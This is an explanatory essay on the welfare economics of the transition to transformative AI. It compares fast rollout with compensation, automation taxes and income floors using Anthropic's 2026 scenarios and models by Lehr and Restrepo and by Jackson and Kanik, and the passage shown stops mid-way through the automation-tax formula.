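# Welfare-maximising pathways for the transition to transformative AI

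## What is being compared and how welfare economics ranks it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Companies and governments influence how quickly AI systems spread through the economy, when taxes begin, when people who lose work start receiving payments, and when new arrangements replace those built for an economy of wage earners. A transition pathway is a dated sequence of these changes. Welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks outcomes by how well people fare in them, offers several ways to compare pathways, which sometimes produce different rankings.

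Much of the disagreement concerns speed. Rapid deployment raises output sooner, but it can also destroy jobs faster than workers find new ones. In the most extreme of three scenarios that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026, the American economy grows at more than seven times its current pace. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) points out that such growth could yield a great deal of extra tax revenue for workers whom AI harms. If a government expects this revenue and can get it to those workers, it has little distributional reason to hold the technology back. If it doubts either, it has to ask how much output a slower rollout would sacrifice and whom it would protect.

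### What counts as transformative

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed comparing transformative AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many readers thought he meant something milder. Open Philanthropy later explained that "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change, and charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the shift that followed the first industrial revolution was larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies the same standard to the AI of its day and finds that even widespread surveillance, already possible with enough funding, fell far short of it.

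Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its consequences, without specifying the technology. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, distinguish transformative AI on this basis from artificial general intelligence, a term for systems that can perform any intellectual task a human can. One threshold they list is real output growth of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the industrial-age average.

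Other economists define transformative AI more strictly. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), it means AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, so that full use of it would automate all human labour. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a 2025 conference whose contributors had to assume something close to this, with millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field. The choice of definition affects what a good policy looks like. Temporary help may be enough for displaced workers, meaning those who lose a job or wages because a machine now does the task, if much work stays with humans and they can in time move to it, but they need lasting support if machines do everything.

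### Rollout, redistribution and institutional reform

A pathway sets dates for three kinds of change. One is rollout, the spread of AI itself. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes rollout as the path of five quantities to 2030: the mass of tasks AI affects, how far AI has spread across those tasks, the productivity gain per task, the share of AI use that automates work instead of assisting it, and the number of new human tasks created per automated task. Each scenario also includes two labour-market frictions. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls from 60 to 45 percent.

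Taxes and transfers belong to redistribution, not to those inputs. Redistribution moves income between groups under existing rules. Institutional reform changes the rules, for example what a government taxes or who owns productive capital. Korinek and colleagues think institutional reform may be needed if AI raises output substantially while displacing work, because people may then need other ways to receive a share of what the economy produces.

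Timing matters because the best policy changes during the transition. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with two groups, workers whose labour AI complements and workers whose labour it substitutes for. It derives the lowest tax on complementary workers that keeps substitutable workers at their old wage. The rate starts at zero, rises to a peak as AI becomes more productive, and then declines. A fixed rate would therefore be too low at some stages or too high at others. The required rate is also higher when the substitutable group is larger relative to the complementary one. Complementary workers are still better off after paying the tax.

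### Slowing progress and slowing adoption

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing technological progress (what AI can do and at what cost) or slowing adoption (how much of it the economy uses). A limit on research or on training new models slows progress. A tax on buying or using technology that replaces workers, known as an automation tax, slows adoption, as does a rule that delays AI use in particular industries. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), for example, compares how many displaced workers leave the labour force for good under adoption paths of different lengths.

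The two ways of slowing the transition have different costs. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models an economy in which a new technology replaces workers in some occupations and becomes cheaper over time, while the displaced workers can move to other jobs only at a limited rate. Employers in the affected occupations pay a worker no more than the machine would cost them, including tax, so taxing the machine raises the wages of everyone still working there. A small tax reduces output very little, because the uses it discourages were barely worthwhile. It also raises revenue that the government can hand back.

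Slower progress raises the same wages as a tax on using the technology, but with a larger loss of production. It makes every unit of the technology already in use more expensive than it would have been, and the government collects no revenue. The production loss from a small tax is second-order, while the loss from slower progress is first-order. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that faster progress always raises welfare once the best available taxes are in place, since a government could reproduce the slower path by taxing use.

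That conclusion takes the path of technology as given. AI developers fund some of their research from sales, so a tax on use may also slow progress. The two policies would then differ less than they do in the model.

### Criteria for comparing outcomes

The least controversial criterion is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A technology that replaces workers seldom meets this criterion unless policy compensates those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, set out when such compensation is possible. If markets are perfect and redistribution costs nothing, technological progress can always make everybody better off, and the same holds if the costs of redistribution are low enough. If they are too high, full compensation may be impossible,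 and it is then rational for those who would lose to oppose the technology.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead, even if they never do. The test came out of a debate about the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's grain tariffs. The encyclopaedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts that Roy Harrod had argued that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everybody was treated as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins considered that assumption unwarranted. Kaldor replied that the possibility of compensation made such comparisons between people unnecessary.

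However, compensation that is never paid does not help a displaced worker. In 1894, Vilfredo Pareto already wanted compensation to count in policy only where governments carry it out, as Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show. Tibor Scitovsky found that the compensation test also has a logical weakness, because a move from one situation to another can pass the test and the move back can then pass it too. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, regards the test as best suited to judging economic efficiency. That is a sensible use for it here, since it identifies the pathway with more to share out but does not assess how it is shared.

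Ranking pathways that leave some people worse off requires a social welfare function, a rule that uses everyone's well-being to produce a single ordering of outcomes. A utilitarian function adds up well-being. A prioritarian function does too, but gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. A worst-off-first function, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes only by the well-being of the worst-off person. Lehr and Restrepo use a general form that sums an increasing and concave function of each household's expected lifetime utility. The result is utilitarian if that function is linear and prioritarian otherwise.

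Even a utilitarian has grounds to compensate displaced workers. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine people who can buy insurance before they know whether they will be innovators or workers. These people would insure themselves, and when the technology arrived, the winners would pay the losers under their contracts. No such market exists. People would need to buy the policy before anyone thought of AI, since the premium rises as soon as the risk becomes plausible, and insurers cannot easily describe inventions that nobody has made. On this view, compensation replaces a missing insurance market, and policymakers who reject it in the name of free markets misunderstand what an ideal market would do.

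### Curvature and the discount rate

To apply any of these functions one needs a measure of well-being. Economists usually take consumption, c, and convert it into utility with the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula:

u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1−θ), with u(c) = ln c when θ = 1.

The parameter θ sets the curvature of the utility function. Marginal utility, the well-being a person gets from one more unit of consumption, equals c^(−θ), so a higher θ makes it fall faster as people become richer. At θ = 0, an extra unit does everyone the same amount of good. If one person consumes 50 and another consumes 120, an extra unit does the poorer person 2.4 times as much good at θ = 1 and 5.76 times as much at θ = 2, where utility is −1/c.

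Curvature also lowers the value of gains that arrive when everyone is already rich. A faster transition typically offers such gains in exchange for early losses to some people, so a high θ weakens the case for speed by putting less weight on the gains and more on the losses.

The discount rate determines how much weight future well-being gets relative to present well-being. Lehr and Restrepo multiply utility at date t by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. At ρ = 0, a year of well-being in the distant future matters as much as one today. A higher rate favours whichever pathway makes people better off at the start. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* lists the disagreements over this rate and over the degree of inequality aversion as two classic ones in philosophy and welfare economics, and more data on AI will not resolve them.

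Consumption is also an incomplete measure of welfare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that welfare depends on health, happiness and meaning too. A job may provide some of these as well as a wage.

### A worked example

Suppose AI displaces 20 of an economy's 100 workers and leaves the other 80 unaffected. They live through two periods of equal weight. Under fast rollout, each unaffected worker consumes 120 in the first period and each displaced worker consumes 50, then everyone consumes 150 in the second. Under slow rollout, each unaffected worker consumes 108 in the first period and each displaced worker consumes 90, then everyone consumes 140 in the second. The table adds two versions of fast rollout with a transfer, and sums utility over all 100 people and both periods.

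| Pathway | Unaffected, period 1 | Displaced, period 1 | Everyone, period 2 | Total consumption | Utility ln c | Utility −1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 120 | 50 | 150 | 25,600 | 962.3 | −1.733 |
| Slow | 108 | 90 | 140 | 24,440 | 958.7 | −1.677 |
| Fast, transfer without loss | 110 | 90 | 150 | 25,600 | 967.1 | −1.616 |
| Fast, 60% of transfer lost | 110 | 66 | 150 | 25,120 | 960.9 | −1.697 |

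Without a transfer, neither speed is a Pareto improvement on the other. Fast rollout yields about 5 percent more total consumption and also ranks higher with log utility, but slow rollout ranks higher with utility of −1/c. The ranking switches at a curvature θ of about 1.4, so two utilitarians who agree on every fact about the economy can still disagree about speed. Under a worst-off-first function, slow rollout ranks higher at any curvature, because the displaced are better off over their lifetimes. Slow rollout also ranks higher under a sufficiently strong prioritarian function. For example, it does so when each person's lifetime log utility U enters the sum as −e^(−U), even though plain log utility favours fast rollout.

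The ranking also depends on how much weight the second period gets. With log utility, slow rollout ranks above fast rollout if the second period counts for less than about 0.48 times as much as the first. If the periods are ten years apart, that weight corresponds to a discount rate of between 7 and 8 percent a year. With utility of −1/c, fast rollout ranks higher only if the second period counts for more than about 2.2 times as much as the first, as it might if it lasted that much longer.

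Slow rollout also leaves consumption permanently lower in this example, ending at 140 instead of 150. If the delay affected only adoption and the economy later caught up, slow rollout would rank higher on log utility too. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether slowing the rollout postpones the gains or permanently reduces them.

If the government takes 10 from each unaffected worker in the first period of fast rollout and shares the 800 among the displaced without losses, each displaced worker receives 40. First-period consumption is then 110 for unaffected workers and 90 for displaced workers, against 108 and 90 under slow rollout, and everyone has 150 afterwards instead of 140. Nobody consumes less than under slow rollout in either period, and everyone consumes more over the two periods combined. Every criterion that respects Pareto improvements therefore ranks fast rollout with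 this transfer first. Because the transfer is possible, fast rollout passes the Kaldor-Hicks test against slow rollout even if the government never makes it.

If 60 percent of the money is lost to administration or payments to people who did not need them, each displaced worker ends up with only 66. With utility of −1/c, slow rollout is again better, at −1.677 against −1.697 for fast rollout. Raising the levy to its best size, about 11.6 per unaffected worker, improves the fast path's total only to −1.696. The two paths break even when close to half of the money is lost.

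A planner with log utility would not make the leaky transfer. For each unit the government takes, the recipient gets only 0.4 units and values them 2.4 times as highly as the person who lost them, so the welfare gain is slightly smaller than the loss. This is why fast rollout does better in the table without the transfer than with it.

### When transfers remove the case for delay

The version without losses illustrates the second welfare theorem, under which a competitive economy can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if the government first redistributes what people own. The government can then fix the distribution separately and leave production fully efficient. Lehr and Restrepo apply this to the displaced workers in their model. If the government could pay people according to the occupation that technology disrupted, it could equalise marginal utility across households, and the best tax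 on the technology would be zero throughout.

Diamond and Mirrlees (1971), in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, reached a similar conclusion about production without assuming such ideal transfers. In their model, the government cannot set lump-sum taxes, which vary from person to person regardless of behaviour, but it can tax every good and every kind of labour at any rate. They ask whether the government should ever leave the economy inside its production frontier, the limit of what its resources and technology can produce.

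Their answer is generally no. If the best policy left some slack in production, the government could pay everyone a slightly larger flat subsidy. Demand would change only a little, the economy could still meet it, and everyone would gain, so the original policy could not have been the best one. A tax on machines that firms use in production pushes the economy inside its production frontier, so a government that has all the other taxes should redistribute through those instead.

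The theorem's conditions are demanding, since pure profits must be absent or go to the state and the government must be able to tax each factor of production separately. Jacquet and Lehmann (2025), in *Generalized Production Efficiency*, show that separate taxation is the key condition, and that with it the theorem holds even under imperfect competition and taxes that are not optimal. Their example is Scandinavian countries, which tax labour and capital income on separate schedules. Such a system can offset a policy that raises returns to capital relative to wages, but not one that lowers the wages of unskilled workers relative to skilled ones, because both groups pay tax on the same schedule. AI that replaces some kinds of labour and complements others creates this difficulty, and Jacquet and Lehmann accept that in many countries their theorem may in practice become an impossibility result.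 Diamond and Mirrlees themselves cautioned, in a passage quoted in *Optimal Tax with Costly Admin*, that limits on "communication, calculation, and administration" restrict how directly one can apply the theory.

When the ideal instruments are missing, the problem becomes one of second best, which means finding the best policy among those available. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when an economy cannot meet one condition for an ideal outcome, meeting the remaining conditions may no longer be desirable. *A Brief History of Second-Best Theory* explains that this was a different question from the one Diamond and Mirrlees asked, because Lipsey and Lancaster took some distortions as fixed and studied how policy should adjust around them. Slow rollout in the example is a second-best policy of this kind. Because it wastes output, it is justified only when transfers would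 waste more.

There may be reasons for delay besides distribution. Beraja and Zorzi (2023) find that a government should tax automation even if it gives no weight to equity, because firms value the effects of automation over time differently from displaced workers and so automate too much. Korinek and Stiglitz add that in an economy with market imperfections, new technology can shrink what is attainable, so that some people necessarily lose. Moving faster also carries a risk of catastrophe, which no transfer between workers can offset.

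There is also a political objection. The second welfare theorem presupposes a government able to redistribute, and *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* warns that those who gain power from AI might use it to resist redistribution. A transfer that is feasible before rollout may not be feasible ten years into it. That possibility favours setting up the taxes and institutions early, even on a pathway where payments start only when people begin to lose their jobs.

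## Fast rollout with compensation for those who lose

On this pathway, firms adopt AI as fast as they find it profitable, and the government uses some of the extra output to compensate those who lose. In the two-period example, this pathway ranked first when transfers cost nothing, but it could fall behind slow rollout once about half of the money was lost in transfer. The case for it therefore depends on how large the losses are relative to the gains, and on how much of the compensation reaches the losers. Economists estimated the losses and gains in 2026. The evidence on whether compensation reaches them is older and less encouraging.

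### The Anthropic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues model AI's effect on incomes by dividing production into a very large number of small tasks, such as reviewing a single contract. Either a worker or capital does each task, whichever costs less. AI can help the worker (augmentation) or take over the task (automation). Korinek and colleagues assume that both uses cut the cost of the task by the same proportion, so both add equally to productivity. But automation moves the whole wage for the task to the owners of capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker was.

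Only cognitive occupations face AI in the model, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. As AI spreads, these occupations need fewer people, and the displaced look for work in all the others. Workers as a whole can still come out ahead if the economy adds capital easily. To a first approximation:

change in log average wage ≈ m·d·a − (2/3) × change in log rental price of capital

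Here m is the share of tasks AI affects, d is the share of those tasks people actually do with AI, and a is the log productivity gain on each task done with AI. The 2/3 is capital's initial share of income divided by labour's. In the middle ("substantial") scenario, m·d·a is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the old price, the average wage would be about 5.5 percent above its no-AI path. But automation raises demand for capital, which pushes up capital's rental price by 4.6 percent and shrinks the wage gain to about 2 percent.

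| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, against no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
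| Labour income, against no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, against no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive wage, against no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, against no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The typical answers imply that GDP will be 8.6 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario.

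Some of the model's simplifications make fast rollout look better than it is. In the model, workers who lose income do not put others out of work by cutting their spending, and anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage of the new one. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, which could close off the jobs that displaced office workers move into.

### Why total labour income hardly changes

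If GDP in 2030 without AI is set at 100, workers receive 60 and capital owners 40. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132.4, of which workers receive 45.2 percent, or 59.8, and capital owners receive the remaining 72.6. Labour's share falls by about a quarter while GDP rises by about a third, so labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, and all of the extra output goes to capital owners.

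More generally, labour income does not fall as long as GDP grows by at least a factor of the old labour share divided by the new one. If the share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, output must rise by 32.7 percent, slightly more than it does in the scenario.

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that enough growth can make up for a falling labour share and leave workers' earnings where they were, so AI may require far less redistribution than the share alone suggests. He ran Anthropic's code forward to a ten-year horizon and found that workers as a group needed a net transfer to be as well off as without AI only in the modest scenario, which has the weakest technology. The likely reason is that the gain per task never improves in that scenario, so automation keeps moving income from wages to capital without adding much output.

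The near-perfect cancellation in 2030 depends partly on the value of one parameter. In the baseline, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price, but this figure is an assumption because nobody has measured the response well. If the response is only 1 percent, the paper reports that GDP rises by 21.3 percent and the labour share falls to 41.2 percent, so labour income is about 50 instead of 60. If capital is available without limit at the old price, labour income is about 70. Tabarrok's point still holds as a warning against reading too much into the labour share, but the same technology could leave workers as a group a sixth poorer or a sixth richer.

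### Losses inside the total

Some workers can lose a lot even when total pay is unchanged. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, and their occupations employ 21.5 percent fewer people than in mid-2026. Together, these changes cut the cognitive wage bill by 31 percent. The wage bill of all other occupations rises by nearly the same amount in absolute terms, because labour there has become scarce. If GDP without AI is set at 100, the published figures imply that cognitive pay falls from about 37 to 26 and other pay rises from about 23 to 34.

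Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping the cognitive group's income at its no-AI level would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy gains almost three times what this group loses, so the government could waste more than 60 percent of the money it raised and still compensate the group fully, although nobody else would then be better off. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that policymakers "should get ready to spend".

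The 9 percent is a rough guide to how much compensation individuals would need. It measures losses to occupations, so it still includes a loss for a former office worker who now earns more as an electrician. But the model leaves out lost seniority and skills. In the past, displaced workers who found new jobs typically took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

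If AI were less capable, compensation would have a much smaller margin for error. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's reach and productivity with the extreme scenario's high automation share, slow re-employment and lack of new human tasks, and assume that capital responds slowly. GDP then rises by 7.2 percent, and holding cognitive incomes steady would take 84 percent of the gain. If administration or badly aimed payments took the other 16 percent, nothing would be left. Compensation is thus easiest to afford when AI is extremely productive, and hardest when AI is good enough to replace people but not much better than them.

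Tabarrok accepts that the total hides differences among workers, but thinks the Anthropic economists overstate how hard the adjustment will be. An occupation can shrink because older workers retire and students train for something else, without anyone becoming unemployed. He concedes that this will make little difference by 2030 but expects it to matter over ten years.

He also suggests moving taxes from labour to consumption. Capital owners do much of the consuming when the labour share is low, so at a share of 45 percent, each dollar of tax moved saves workers a net 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would save them 2.75 percent of GDP without raising total revenue. However, the savings would go to everyone who earns a wage, including workers in the occupations that gained. Cognitive workers earn about 43 percent of labour income in the extreme scenario, so if tax bills fell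 in proportion to pay, they would get about 1.2 percent of GDP, compared with the 9 percent they had lost. The unemployed would pay more tax on what they buy and have no wage tax to save, and Tabarrok agrees that they would still need direct payments.

Finally, he replies that governments have paid out large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, during a contraction, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP after abolition. These cases show that a state can find the money quickly. But the pandemic benefits were temporary and less than a third of what would be needed, and Britain made its payment once, to people with property and influence. Cognitive workers would need payments every year until they found equally good work.

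### Taxing the workers who gain

In the Anthropic model, capital owners are the obvious people to tax. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches a different answer because workers build AI in its model. It distinguishes substitutable workers, who do work such as customer service, translation and routine coding, from complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, whom AI companies need and other firms also want. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, uses AI without competing with it or building it.

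The pay gap follows from two conditions. While firms use both AI and substitutable workers for the same tasks, the wage of those workers, w_S, has to equal the price of AI. Competition among AI producers also pushes that price down to the cost of production, which depends on w_S, on the complementary wage w_C, and on AI productivity A. Putting the two together gives

w_C / w_S = (ΦA)^(1/α)

where α is the share of complementary labour in the cost of building AI and Φ is a constant that depends on α. The number of workers in each group does not appear. Training more engineers would therefore not narrow the gap while AI is still displacing people, since the extra engineers would go and build more AI.

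As AI improves, substitutable workers' wages fall in absolute terms, the third group's wages rise in line with GDP, and complementary workers' wages rise faster than GDP. The government can tax complementary workers to compensate substitutable ones, at a rate that depends on its goal. If the goal is to keep substitutable workers at their old consumption, the rate rises to a peak and then declines, as described earlier. If the goal is to give everyone the same percentage gain, the rate keeps rising as AI improves.

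Suppose the two groups are equal in size, both start on a wage of 1.00, and α is 0.8. Suppose also that their two kinds of work each earn 40 percent of the income from producing final goods, and the third group earns the other 20 percent. With these values, the model gives the following results.

| AI productivity (1.0 = just competitive) | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | GDP | Tax rate that keeps losers whole | Tax rate that shares gains equally |
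|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.7 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 22% | 25% |
| 3.6 | 0.42 | 2.11 | 1.27 | 27% | 40% |
| 5.8 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 1.50 | 26% | 44% |

The tax rate needed to compensate losers fully eventually falls, because a substitutable worker can never lose more than 1.00 while the taxed complementary wage keeps growing. Under equal sharing, the target income rises with GDP and the gap that the tax has to close widens. If r is the ratio of the complementary wage to the substitutable wage, the equal-sharing rate in this example is (r − 1)/2r, which rises towards one half as r grows. Complementary workers still gain under either policy. In the second row, they keep about 1.10 after paying the tax that fully compensates the losers.

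The gains from AI are smallest relative to workers' losses early in the transition. When AI productivity has risen by 70 percent, GDP is up by only 5 percent, but substitutable workers have already lost 30 percent of their pay and the keep-whole rate has risen from zero to 22 percent. A government that waits for the big increase in output before it starts taxing would leave these workers uncompensated during this early period.

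Jackson and Kanik also consider an AI industry with a single producer. A monopolist charges more and sells less, so it displaces fewer people and leaves a smaller surplus to share. Near the start, its profits grow more slowly than the losses of substitutable workers, so a profit tax alone cannot fund full compensation and the government must also tax complementary workers. Later, the profit tax is enough. Complementary workers are always better off after tax if the government restores competition, for example by capping the price.

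In the model, these taxes don't reduce output because everyone works the same amount whatever the rate. But a 44 percent levy on top of existing taxes would probably lead some engineers to work less, retire early or move abroad. The government would also have to distinguish the two groups, and Jackson and Kanik note that a coder competes with AI tools and can also help train and deploy them. An income tax on high earners would be easier to run, but it would also tax well-paid people in the third group and substitutable workers whose salaries had not yet fallen.

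### Whether the money arrives

The United States has tried compensating workers hurt by an economic change that benefited the country overall. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme Congress created in 1962, offered retraining and extended income support to people who lost their jobs to imports. Groups of workers had to petition the Department of Labor, which had to certify that trade had caused the job losses.

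Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared local labour markets with different exposure to Chinese imports in *The China Syndrome* (2013). Their estimates imply that payments under the programme rose by less than one cent for each dollar of labour income that exposed areas lost. Disability insurance payments rose more than thirty times as much. Much of the help therefore came through a scheme that pays people only if they cannot work, which does little to move them into new jobs.

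Korinek and colleagues cite this episode when they warn that compensation mostly does not happen on its own. A programme that requires proof of what caused a job loss would probably do even worse with AI. When a factory closes because a foreign rival has undercut it, officials can see the closure and the imports. A firm that adopts AI may instead stop replacing people who leave. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) points to weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the most exposed American occupations. A graduate whom nobody hires has no job loss to claim for. The same problem limits Tabarrok's argument about retirement and entry, since an occupation that shrinks without layoffs can still harm young people who trained for it.

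### Insurance, income floors and brakes

Several 2026 proposals aim to set up better compensation in advance. For example, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes insurance to protect workers from AI-driven disruption in the labour market. How much such insurance helps depends on which event triggers a payment.

Most existing schemes pay out when someone loses a job. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, about 70 percent of the fall in the cognitive wage bill comes from jobs that disappear and 30 percent from lower pay in the jobs that remain. That split depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. If wages are fully flexible, cognitive pay falls by 42 percent but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, so insurance against job loss would pay very few of them. If wages are very rigid, pay does not fall at all and unemployment among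 these workers reaches 24 percent. A scheme that works in both cases would have to compare people's current and past earnings, whether or not they had changed jobs.

Insurance against job loss alone would at least be affordable. In the extreme scenario, where 11.9 percent of the labour force is out of work, paying every unemployed person half of the average no-AI wage would cost the government about 2.8 percent of GDP a year, not much more than American unemployment benefits cost in 2020. Tabarrok's precedent is a good one for this narrower kind of compensation.

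Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies for their effects on welfare and democratic agency, their feasibility, and whether they would hold up across different futures. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It recommends starting from an income floor, through a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Its ranking comes from an automated multi-agent method, so it is closer to structured judgement than to evidence of how people respond to payments.

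A negative income tax guarantees a minimum income, G, and withdraws it at a rate t as earnings rise. A person who earns y receives G − t·y until the payment reaches zero, at earnings of G/t. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, someone with no earnings gets $20,000, someone who earns $20,000 gets $10,000, and payments stop at earnings of $40,000. Eligibility depends only on income, so nobody has to show that AI was responsible. This removes the main obstacle in Trade Adjustment Assistance and also covers graduates who never found a first job. The policy is attractive to a government that cannot tell which scenario it is in, because payments rise automatically if earnings collapse and stay small if they do not.

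But a floor does not fully compensate the losers. An office manager whose salary drops from $90,000 to $60,000 gets nothing from it. A prioritarian might accept this, since poorer people need the money more, but AI has still left the manager worse off, so the pathway is no longer a Pareto improvement. The floor does, however, cost less than full compensation. If G were a tenth of GDP per member of the labour force, payments to the unemployed in the extreme scenario would cost about 1.2 percent of GDP, not counting payments to low earners and people outside the labour force.

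Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that safety nets of this kind have failed before and could idle millions of workers. This concern has some force here because the pathway depends on displaced people moving into occupations that are short of labour. But Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, argues that research generally finds that such payments discourage work only to a limited extent, and that this effect matters less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy. For a short-lived rise in unemployment, she favours insurance combined with help to change sector. If joblessness is large and persistent, she would shift the emphasis to an income guarantee. Her distinction suggests having a negative income tax in place from the start but relying mainly on insurance for as long as there are jobs to return to.

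Other proposals treat compensation as only part of the response. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Transfers to displaced workers fit best among the buffers, and a government following the whole framework would also be prepared to slow AI down or change its direction. Anthropic takes a similar position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It proposes starting with expanded unemployment insurance, support for particular sectors and relief for basic needs. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would favour raising new tax revenue and sharing it more broadly, such as through a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund, but it is less sure which policies would be right in that case.

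In the Anthropic model, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a government that waited for the first clear signs of the extreme case could have only two or three years before unemployment reached nearly 12 percent. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify delaying help for workers. Legislating the triggers and payment rates early would cost little if AI had only modest effects, because few people would then qualify. Anthropic also wants policymakers to consider the pace of rollout if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, including incentives for firms to manage displacement gradually.

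## A temporary tax that slows automation

If a government cannot target compensation precisely to displaced workers, it can slow the spread of the technology while they find other work. It would tax automation early, share out the revenue, and let the tax fall to zero as people leave the affected jobs. The technology would still become as widespread as it would have without the tax, but later. Several groups of economists have calculated the best rate for such a tax, mostly arriving at between 1 and 10 percent. But they studied robots and routine office software, which left most jobs in place, so their results apply only partly to AI that could do almost any job.

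### Islands and machines

Lehr and Restrepo picture the labour market as a set of islands. Each island is a kind of job, and the economy combines the output of all of them into a single final good. Everyone starts on the same wage, which can be set at 1. Then a technology arrives that can do the work of some islands. A machine that replaces one worker costs 1/A, where A is the technology's productivity and rises over time. No employer on a disrupted island will pay a worker more than the machine costs, so the wage there falls to

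w_x = (1 + τ)/A

where τ is the tax rate on the machine. Wages on the other islands rise, because the economy now gets some of its inputs more cheaply and wants more of the labour that goes with them.

All workers on a disrupted island want to leave, but only some can each year. They move to unaffected work at a yearly rate α, the reallocation rate, so a fraction e^(−αt) are still there after t years. Workers lose income only while they wait to move, and afterwards they earn more than they did before the technology existed.

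In Lehr and Restrepo's numbers for American routine jobs, about 28 percent of workers start on disrupted islands, and the machines end up costing 26 percent less than the old wage. Without a tax, the wage of a worker still on a disrupted island therefore falls from 1 to 0.74. The same numbers imply that everyone else's wage rises to 1.12.

### The tax formula

Suppose the government raises the tax just enough to reduce the number of machines in use by 1 percent. It loses some tax revenue on those machines. In return, wages rise on the disrupted islands and fall a little elsewhere, which moves income towards people who need it more. At the best tax rate, the revenue loss and the distributional gain are equal. For a single technology, this gives

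τ = Σ (ℓ_x w_x / m) × (χ_x/χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln w_x/∂ln k)

where the sum runs over all islands, disrupted or not.

The last factor is the effect of technology on wages, meaning the percentage by which the wage on an island falls when the number of machines, k, rises by 1 percent. If machines hardly affect wages, discouraging them does little for workers, so the tax should be low.

The middle factor is the gap in marginal utility. χ_x is the social value of one more dollar for someone on island x, and χ̄ is the population average. The gap is large if displaced workers have to cut their consumption sharply, so it is larger when they cannot borrow or have no insurance against being among the last to leave.

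The first factor compares the wages of the workers still on the island, ℓ_x w_x, with total spending on the machines, m. A higher wage on a disrupted island helps only the people who still work there, so as they leave, this factor and the tax both shrink towards zero. Early in the transition, almost all the workers are still on the island and firms have bought few machines, so a tax helps many people and distorts little spending.

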